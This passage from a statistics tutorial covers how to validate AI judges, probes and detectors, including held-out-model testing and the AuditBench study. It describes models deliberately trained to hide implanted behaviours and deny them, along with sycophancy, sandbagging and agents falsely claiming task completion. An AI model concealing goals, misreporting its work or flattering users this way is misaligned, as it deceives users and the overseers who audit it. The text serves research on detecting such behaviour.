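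A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that gives every response the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare judges that use different scales. Doubling every score or changing the 9 to 900 would leave it at 0.75. But AUROC doesn't show what the scores are based on. A judge that gives longer responses higher scores can have a high AUROC if responses with the failure tend to be longer.

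The same number is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives it its name. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each cut-off, from highest to lowest.

| Flag scores of at least | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
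| 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, rising by a quarter at each failing response and moving right by a fifth at each sound one. The area under it divides into five strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, and their areas add up to 0.75. Each strip's height is the share of failing responses that rank above one particular sound response, so the total area equals the share of all failing-sound pairs in which the failing response ranks higher.

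### Flagging more and discriminating better

With a cut-off of 6, this judge catches three of the four failures and flags one sound response. With a cut-off of 3, it catches all four and flags three sound responses. The judge is no better at telling failures from sound responses at the lower cut-off, because its scores haven't changed.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. Its measure of discrimination is d-prime (d′), the distance between the average scores of the failing and sound cases in units of their spread. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a single pair of error rates is enough to calculate it:

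d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, pairs this with a formula for the position of the cut-off, c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)]. A cut-off midway between the two averages has c = 0, and a positive c means that the judge needs more evidence before it flags anything.

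Suppose one judge flags 69% of failing responses and 7% of sound ones, while another flags 93% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in c, which is about +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The second judge catches more failures because it flags all responses more readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that when a model checks another model's work, a longer record of the steps taken may make the checker reject more answers, including correct ones, without making it better at finding errors.

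Some settings change both the cut-off and discrimination. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a pre-registered study of three models over 168,000 trials, tested whether changing the temperature acts like shifting the cut-off. Raising the temperature shifted the cut-off, but it also raised AUROC. A team that changes a judge's temperature therefore has to measure discrimination again.

Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, shown in the last column of the table above. It measures how well an instrument separates the two groups at one cut-off, and it is simpler than d′ because it doesn't assume bell curves. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing between judges by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2, because most evaluations compare models and J is the fraction of a true difference between two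 models that appears in the measured rates. In the earlier sycophancy example, J was 0.70, so a true rise of 5 points appeared as a rise of 3.5.

One of their examples comes from a proprietary set of 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Sound responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
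| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that flagged nothing would score 0.917 and beat both. Collot and colleagues conclude from J that judge A is better, and at these cut-offs it is the better choice for comparing models. But the counts give a d′ of 1.76 for A and 1.60 for B, and with only 83 violations, sampling error could explain that gap. The judges differ mostly in c, which is 0.18 for A and 0.64 for B. On the bell-curve assumption, lowering B's cut-off until its false-positive rate matched A's would raise its true-positive rate from 0.57 to about 0.71, most of the way to A's 0.76. A team that can adjust the cut-off should therefore compare AUROC or d′ first and choose the cut-off afterwards.

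Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy. The simulation drew each judge's two error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than any a team would consider using.

### When failures are rare

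AUROC, d′ and J don't depend on how common the failure is. This makes them convenient for comparing results across datasets, but it also means they can't show what fraction of an instrument's flags are correct.

Take an instrument with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a failure that occurs in 1% of responses. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are failing and the instrument flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound responses, which is 495. Only 80 of its 575 flags are correct, or about 14%. The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is

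share of flags that are correct = TPR × prevalence / [TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)].

Under the bell-curve assumption, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.96, which most readers would consider excellent. If the failure occurred in 20% of responses, 80% of the flags would be correct. Test sets often contain about as many failing cases as sound ones, so the share of correct flags can be far higher on a test set than in ordinary use.

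Youden's J also becomes a poor way to choose the cut-off when failures are rare. It gives equal weight to one point of true-positive rate and one point of false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 1%, finding one more failure therefore offsets 99 more false alarms. This may be acceptable if a person can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but not if each one starts an investigation.

Unlike AUROC, the area under the precision–recall curve depends on the failure rate. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. The curve shows how precision changes as the cut-off falls and recall rises, so its area measures the average precision as the instrument finds more of the failures. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each failing response. For the nine responses above, this gives (1/1 + 2/3 +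 3/4 + 4/7)/4, or about 0.75. If there were ten sound responses at each of the five sound scores instead of one, AUROC would still be 0.75, but the precision–recall area would fall to about 0.38.

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well a model's uncertainty during its reasoning predicts a wrong answer. Failure rates in the study ranged from 5% to 84%, and Thoria and colleagues argue that AUROC can stay high at such rates even when precision on the rarer class is poor. Random guessing gives a precision–recall area equal to the failure rate, so a score of 0.60 would be far better than guessing at a failure rate of 5% but worse than guessing at 84%. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across datasets, although this isn't a serious problem for the study, which mainly compares detectors on the same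 responses.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, contrary to widespread belief, the precision–recall area is not always the better metric when failures are rare. It also shows that the metric can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. In a safety evaluation, an instrument's score could therefore rise more when it improves on scenarios where models often fail than when it improves on scenarios where failures are rare and harder to find by other means.

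A more direct approach is to choose the highest false-positive rate the team can tolerate, such as 1%, and report the true-positive rate there. Two instruments with the same AUROC can have very different true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate.

Instrument A detects one kind of failure perfectly and no others. It scores 60% of failing responses above every sound one and spreads the other 40% evenly among the sound responses, so these score higher in half of their pairings with sound responses. Its AUROC is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. Instrument B wrongly gives high scores to one kind of sound response, such as one that quotes a user's mistake in order to correct it. These make up 20% of the sound responses and score above every failing one, while the other 80% score below every failing one, so its AUROC is also 0.80.

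| | Instrument A | Instrument B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| True-positive rate at a 20% false-positive rate | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Only A is useful for automatic flagging. But B is better for a team that wants to miss nothing and has time to read a fifth of the sound responses.

### Probes for sycophancy and deception

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report both kinds of figure in their preprint *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They tested activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sycophancy training examples, a professor states a belief and asks the model what it believes. A reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim. Bajwa and Poesio trained these probes on questions about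 cities, translations, companies and general claims, then tested them on 1,000 arithmetic examples, half of them sycophantic. They also tested other probes for detecting deception and high-stakes conversations.

| Test set | Probe | AUROC (95% interval) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 (0.86 to 0.90) | 0.200 |
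| Sycophancy, arithmetic | Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.861 (0.84 to 0.88) | 0.050 |
| High stakes, same source as training | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.962 (0.95 to 0.97) | 0.398 |
| High stakes, same source as training | Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.684 |
| Deception, role-play | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.706 (0.67 to 0.74) | 0.078 |

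The best sycophancy probe has a respectable AUROC but misses 80% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of replies were sycophantic, only about 17% of the replies it flagged would actually be sycophantic. The two high-stakes probes have almost the same AUROC, yet one catches 68% of high-stakes cases and the other catches 40%.

The low-false-positive figures are less precise than the AUROCs. With 500 candid replies in the arithmetic set, a 1% false-positive rate means five false alarms, so the few highest-scoring candid replies determine the cut-off. Five in 500 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%. One of the deception sets has only 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 3.7%. Bajwa and Poesio report no figure at 1% for any set with fewer than 100 negatives.

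The sycophancy probes may also have learned to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. In the training data, 29% of the candid replies agree with the user because the user is right. Suppose the arithmetic set has a similar share. A detector that recognised only agreement would score sycophantic replies above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and level with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855, which is close to what the probes achieved. It would also do badly at a 1% false-positive rate, because it could not catch sycophantic agreement without flagging honest agreement too. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut. Doing so would require comparing sycophantic replies only with candid replies that agree with the user.

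Many studies of detectors make AUROC their main result. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false positives but leaves that analysis to future work. That is reasonable for a study of how models represent lies internally. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, use AUROC to compare 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. They took the reference labels from GPT-4o-mini and excluded responses that it labelled as abstentions. The AUROCs therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini on the remaining responses, and wrongly flagging "I don't know" as a hallucination does not lower a detector's score.

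### Calibration

Some instruments report a probability instead of a score on an arbitrary scale. An instrument is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the responses it scores at 0.30 fail. Calibration and discrimination are independent. An instrument that gives every response a 1% probability of failing, when 1% of responses fail, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every probability from a calibrated instrument makes it miscalibrated but doesn't change its AUROC.

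A change in the failure rate can also upset calibration. Suppose an instrument is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of failing and sound responses. The responses it scores at 0.90 then include nine failing ones for every sound one. If ordinary use has 99 sound responses for every failing one, the responses with that score would include nine failing ones for every 99 sound ones. Their true probability of failure would be 9/108, or about 8%.

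Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Cacioli objects that this measure mixes a model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to sound confident. A plot of predicted against observed frequencies is more informative because it shows where the errors are.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, reviewed 32 measures for medical prediction. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of scores in each outcome group, and a measure of practical usefulness such as net benefit. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives multiplied by an agreed weight. If a team thinks finding one failure is worth 20 false alarms, each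 false alarm counts as 1/20, and the instrument with 80 correct flags and 495 false ones has a net benefit of 80 − 495/20, or about 55 failures per 10,000 responses. Flagging nothing would score 0, and flagging everything would score −395. The weight is a value judgment, but choosing a cut-off always involves one, and the team has to state it to calculate net benefit.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

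A team that only wants to know how often a model fails doesn't need every flag to be correct, because it can apply the medical-screening correction from the first section. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a true-positive rate of 0.80, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and an observed rate of 12%, the estimated true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 9.3%. The denominator is Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

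As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the formula fails when an instrument flags failing and sound responses equally often, because the denominator, J, is then zero. Such an instrument provides no information about the true rate. When J is small but above zero, the formula magnifies errors in the observed rate, so with J = 0.10 an error of one point becomes ten points in the estimate. The estimate can also be negative. For the team's instrument, an observed rate of 4% would give −1.3%, which means either that chance produced few flags or that the false-positive rate is lower than the team thought.

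Uncertainty in both error rates adds to the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose the team observed 120 flags in 1,000 responses and estimated its error rates from 100 failing and 200 sound responses with human labels. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend is then about 4% to 14%. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, because most of the 1,000 responses are sound. Labelling more sound responses would therefore narrow the interval more than labelling more failing ones. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, for example ten responses of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

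A more serious problem is the requirement that the error rates stay the same on new responses. If the instrument flags 8% of a new model's sound responses instead of 5%, the same 12% flag rate corresponds to a true failure rate of 5.6%, not 9.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen to newer methods because it remains unbiased when the proportion of failures changes. But this holds only if the judge's verdict depends on nothing except whether the response is correct.

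*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails badly. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen (95% interval) |
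|---|---:|
| True difference | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the correction with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ adjusts the accuracy in the human-labelled sample using the judge's verdicts on the larger set. It gave the right ranking, but its interval excluded the true difference.

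The mathematics questions were less extreme, with J between 0.40 and 0.52 for the same judge and no clear difference in J between the models. The true gap in accuracy was 0.3 points, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates still gave −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. These checks can warn of a problem but can't rule one out, since the mathematics correction was wrong even though J did not clearly differ between the models.

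Other recent work applies the same estimator to language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator's large-sample behaviour assuming that the labelled and new samples are independent and J is not zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* requires the judge to do better than guessing. Neither paper's assumptions guarantee an accurate correction if the judge treats two models differently.

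### Confidence intervals for AUROC

An AUROC from a finite test set needs a confidence interval. DeLong's method is a common choice, and *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes how it builds on the comparisons between positive and negative cases. For a single AUROC, the method finds the share of each response's pairs that are ranked correctly and measures how much these shares vary. In the nine-response example, the shares are 100%, 80%, 80% and 40% for the failing responses, and 25%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100% for the sound ones. Dividing the variance of each group by its size and adding the results gives 0.0158 + 0.0188 = 0.0346, so the standard error is 0.186. The 95% interval is 0.75 ± 0.36, or 0.39 to 1.11. The upper limit exceeds 1, the highest possible AUROC, because the method uses a normal approximation that needs far more than nine responses.

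The bootstrap avoids that approximation. It draws a new sample of the same size from the responses, with replacement, calculates AUROC, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It also works for other metrics. The *pROC* software (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) calculates intervals for AUROC, for the part of the area at low false-positive rates and for single operating points.

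A bootstrap only resamples the responses it has, so if every failing case outscores every sound one, the same is true in every resample and the interval has no width. Several of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes perfectly separated the two groups of test examples drawn from the training source, and their reported intervals run from 1.00 to 1.00. With only about 60 examples in each group, these intervals do not show that the probes never make mistakes.

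Both methods also assume that the test cases are independent, which is often untrue of evaluation data. If a team collects ten responses to each of 50 scenarios, it has 500 responses, but responses to the same scenario tend to resemble one another. If they were identical, the team would have only 50 independent observations, and an interval based on 500 would be about three times too narrow. According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's method also treats the model under test as fixed, so its interval reflects variation from sampling the test cases but not from training the model.

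Medical researchers have the same problem with repeated measurements. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) developed adjusted intervals for cases such as two eyes from one person or several people from one family. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which concerns repeated blood tests on pigs, found that the ordinary bootstrap works only when differences between animals are negligible. Its remedy is to resample whole animals instead of single measurements. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to resample whole scenarios with all their responses, or whole models if the claim is meant to cover models outside the test.

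## Testing on held-out models

Resampling whole models shows how much a result would vary among models like those in the test, but not whether the instrument works on a different kind of model. To test that, a team needs held-out models, which were not used to build, tune or choose the instrument.

### Why new prompts are not enough

Teams often hold out prompts instead of models. They develop an evaluation method on some prompts and test it on the rest, using the same models throughout. This shows whether the method works only on particular prompts, but not whether it depends on behavior specific to those models.

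Suppose a team builds a sycophancy detector from the responses of two chatbots that usually give in with the words "You're absolutely right". A detector that looks for this phrase will do well on new questions to the same chatbots, because they keep using it. It will miss a third chatbot that gives in to a user's wrong answer by writing, "On reflection, it is Lyon." Developers mostly want to use a detector on their next model, so testing it on a new chatbot is more relevant than testing it on new questions.

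Survey researchers have the same problem, because people sampled from the same area form a cluster, just as one chatbot's responses do. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) explains that a random split can put members of one cluster in both the training and the test data. The prediction model can then use whatever is peculiar to that cluster, which inflates its test results.

### How a model leaks into an instrument

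A model can influence an instrument without appearing in any training data, for example when researchers refine a judge's prompt. They read the judge's mistakes on some models' responses, change the prompt and repeat until the mistakes are rare. The final prompt then suits those models, so the error rates measured on them are too low.

Models can also influence a test through the selection of its items. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, chose grammar questions that had been answered wrongly by members of a panel of five models, each from a different family. This could lower the scores of other models in those families. To check, the paper rescored each family on the questions that would have qualified without its panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale from −1 to 1. They still rose without the panel members themselves,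 so a model could lose points because of mistakes made by another model in its family.

A team that picks the cut-off with the highest Youden's J on its development responses should also expect a lower J on responses from new models.

The choice of judge causes a similar problem, and new test items may not solve it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers a system tuned with one judge and then tested on new tasks with another. The coefficient λ measures how much the final judge shares the first judge's bias, for example towards long or plausible answers. At λ = 0 the judges' errors are unrelated, and at λ = 1 the final judge is effectively the same as the first. Choosing a final judge from another model family doesn't guarantee a low λ, since judges from different families can share a bias.

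Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. However, one of the two was the judge's own, so the judge may have been favouring itself rather than its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded judges' own answers and still found the bias in every family it tested. Adjusting for how probable the text was under each judge reduced the effect by 61%, which suggests that judges partly reward familiar wording. The bias may not be universal, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

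One way to prevent judges from favouring models in their own family is to use judges from other families. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models, drops any judge made by the tested model's vendor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used a judging panel of GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3 because no auditor or target came from their families. Using judges from other families doesn't prevent biases that all the judges share.

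### Splits by model, family and release date

The simplest split holds out one model at a time. The team develops the instrument on the other models, tests it on the held-out model, and repeats this for each model. The test is weak if the held-out model is closely related to some of the others, such as when one fine-tune of Llama is held out and five remain. *AI Cartography* (2026) notes that many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes, merges or quantizations (compressed copies) of a few base models.

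Leave-one-family-out testing removes the relatives too:

1. Set aside every model from one family, with all its responses.
2. Make every choice, including the prompt, judge, features and cut-off, using only the other families.
3. Run the finished instrument on the family set aside.
4. Repeat for each family, and report each result as well as the average.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) followed this procedure in a study of language models trained on their own output. It held out each of three families (GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2) in turn and used only the other two to choose among 15 pairs of features. The average AUROC on the held-out families was 0.935. This average weighted the families equally because GPT-2 supplied 381 of the 660 cases. However, the researchers had already inspected all three families, and rerunning the selection does not remove what they learned from the data. They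 call the analysis a sensitivity check.

Holding out a whole family can give very different results from holding out one of its members. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows this with families of datasets instead of models. A detector trained on four datasets about regulatory compliance had an average AUROC of 0.552 on seven safety datasets. In the opposite direction the average was 0.476, and on legal texts it was 0.314, so the detector mostly ranked the cases backwards. Detectors trained on the target datasets themselves reached 0.78 to 0.98, so the datasets were learnable.

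A method can have a high average score over held-out models and still fail completely on some of them. *FailureScope* (2026) predicts which tasks a model will fail from the failures of similar models. Its average AUROC over 17 held-out models was 0.84, but the results for individual models ranged from 0.51, close to guessing, to 1.00. The worst results were for older open models with little benchmark data.

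Splitting by release date means developing the evaluation method on older models and testing it on newer ones, which is the order in which a team would use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists changes between model versions as a threat to validity, because a result for GPT-4 may not hold for GPT-4o. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses both kinds of split to test a detector for agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. When one model at a time was held out of a customer-service benchmark, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.913, with a low of 0.847. A detector trained on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, reached only 0.73 on newer models. But the newer models also ran on a later version of the benchmark, and the detector had only two models to learn from, so the difference in release dates may not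 explain the whole drop.

### When the sample size is the number of models

Suppose a team tests an instrument on two models known to fail and three known to be sound, and both failing models score higher than all the sound ones. If the scores were unrelated to the failure, each of the ten possible pairs of models would be equally likely to get the two highest scores, so this perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in ten. With three failing and four sound models, it would arise one time in 35.

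| Failing models | Sound models | Possible assignments | Chance of a perfect ranking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 5% |

Collecting more responses doesn't change these figures. A thousand responses from each of five models make each model's average more precise, but there are still only ten assignments. Treating the responses as 5,000 independent tests would be pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as counting non-independent observations as if they were independent. It recommends reducing each independent unit to one number before the analysis, which means one number per model for a claim about models in general.

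Trying several judges makes a lucky result more likely. If a team tries five useless judges on the five models, and each independently has a 10% chance of ranking the models perfectly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The team therefore needs to choose its judge before testing on held-out models.

The evidence is weaker still if the failing and sound models come from different families. Suppose the three failing models are all fine-tunes of Llama and the four sound ones are all fine-tunes of Qwen. An instrument that only detected Llama's style would rank them perfectly, so the figure of one in 35 would mean little. If possible, each family should include both failing and sound models.

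Standard significance tests may also be unreliable with so few models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that a nominal 5% error rate can actually be 8% to 12% when tests treat models as clusters and there are only 11 to 20 of them.

### The design effect

A team that analyses single responses can estimate how much information it loses because responses from the same model resemble one another. The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of equal size,

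design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of responses per model. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If a team collects 50 responses from each of ten models and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 responses carry as much information as about 85 independent ones. A confidence interval that accounts for this clustering is √5.9, or about 2.4, times as wide as one that ignores it. Collecting more responses from the same ten models could never raise the equivalent number of independent responses above 10/0.1 = 100. If the team instead collected ten responses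 from each of 50 models, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 500 responses would be equivalent to about 263 independent ones.

The ICC may be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies how often language models name individual people, measured an ICC of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule and found ICCs of about 0.9. Correcting for this correlation widened the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 points to 7.5. If responses from the same model had an ICC of 0.9, the 500 responses above would carry as much information as about 11 independent ones, hardly more than the number of models.

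Teams that validate an instrument should calculate the ICC separately for failing and sound cases. A good instrument gives failing models high scores and sound models low ones, and a pooled calculation would count that difference as clustering. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives this warning about repeated verdicts on the same item. The formula is also only approximate for AUROC, which is a rescaled Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) suggests a nonparametric ICC for that statistic.

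The design effect can widen an interval that should be narrower if every model supplies both failing and sound responses. The team can then compare responses within each model, which cancels out differences between models. *Who Gets Named* makes the equivalent point about prompts. Every model answered every prompt, which made comparisons between models more precise, so widening their intervals to account for clustering by prompt would have been a mistake.

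A report should give counts for the unit its claims are about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

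### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) shows how much the choice of test models can affect the evaluation of a method. The team built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test techniques for discovering such behaviours. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 behaviours include flattery, made-up citations, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

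Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaved this way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used replies with the confessions edited out. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and the resulting models confessed less than those trained with SFT. There was one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two concealment methods, making 56 in total.

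The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. An automated investigator can repeat the test indefinitely, but human teams in auditing games, including one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), can't investigate the same model again once they know its hidden behaviour.

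| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---:|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of a reply, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
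| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different results from different training methods. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% on models trained on documents with SFT concealment but 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with KTO concealment. The best tool, text completion with a helper, found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% in those with KTO concealment. On transcript-trained models with KTO concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat. A team that had tested only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated the technique.

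Success also depended on the behaviour. With Petri transcripts, the investigator detected deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it detected the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, down from 60. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, tools that read internal activity didn't help. A helper that generated user messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with SFT concealment, because the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

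Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 development models, covering six behaviours and only SFT concealment, to choose settings such as the strength of steering. Their reported results include these models, so some of the test models were not held out. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, raised detection of opposition to AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight, but on a development model. Tools that read internal activity also did better than plain chat on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but worse on models with KTO concealment. This may be because KTO models are harder, or because the chosen settings suit SFT models. Comparing results on the six development behaviours with results on the other eight would help to separate these explanations.

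All 56 models come from one base model, so the main results can't show whether a technique works on another family. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and released versions based on Qwen 3 14B for others to test. The success rate counts only correct guesses, and the investigator can make nine wrong ones without penalty, so it doesn't measure how often a technique would report a problem in a model that has none.

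Even a carefully built model organism can have an unintended trait that distinguishes it from other models. The first KTO models often continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a bug affecting 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, then retrained the models and reran the experiments. If the bug had affected only the failing models in a known-groups test, an instrument could have scored perfectly by detecting the extra user messages.

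### A screen for confidence signals

Some systems withhold answers that a model is not confident about, which helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested a screen meant to identify models whose confidence is uninformative. Twenty models from seven families each answered 524 questions and, for each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The screen used the pattern of keeping and withdrawing to label 14 models Valid, three Indeterminate and three Invalid.

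The criterion was AUROC, measuring how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It averaged 0.624 for the Valid models and 0.357 for the Invalid ones. The averages differed by 2.81 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a very large effect.

All 14 Valid models had a higher AUROC than all three Invalid ones. There are 680 ways to choose three models out of 17, so chance alone would produce this result about 0.15% of the time, close to the reported p-value of 0.002. But some agreement was expected, because the screen and the criterion use the same answers and both measure whether confidence tracks correctness. Cacioli calls this a "near-neighbour" test.

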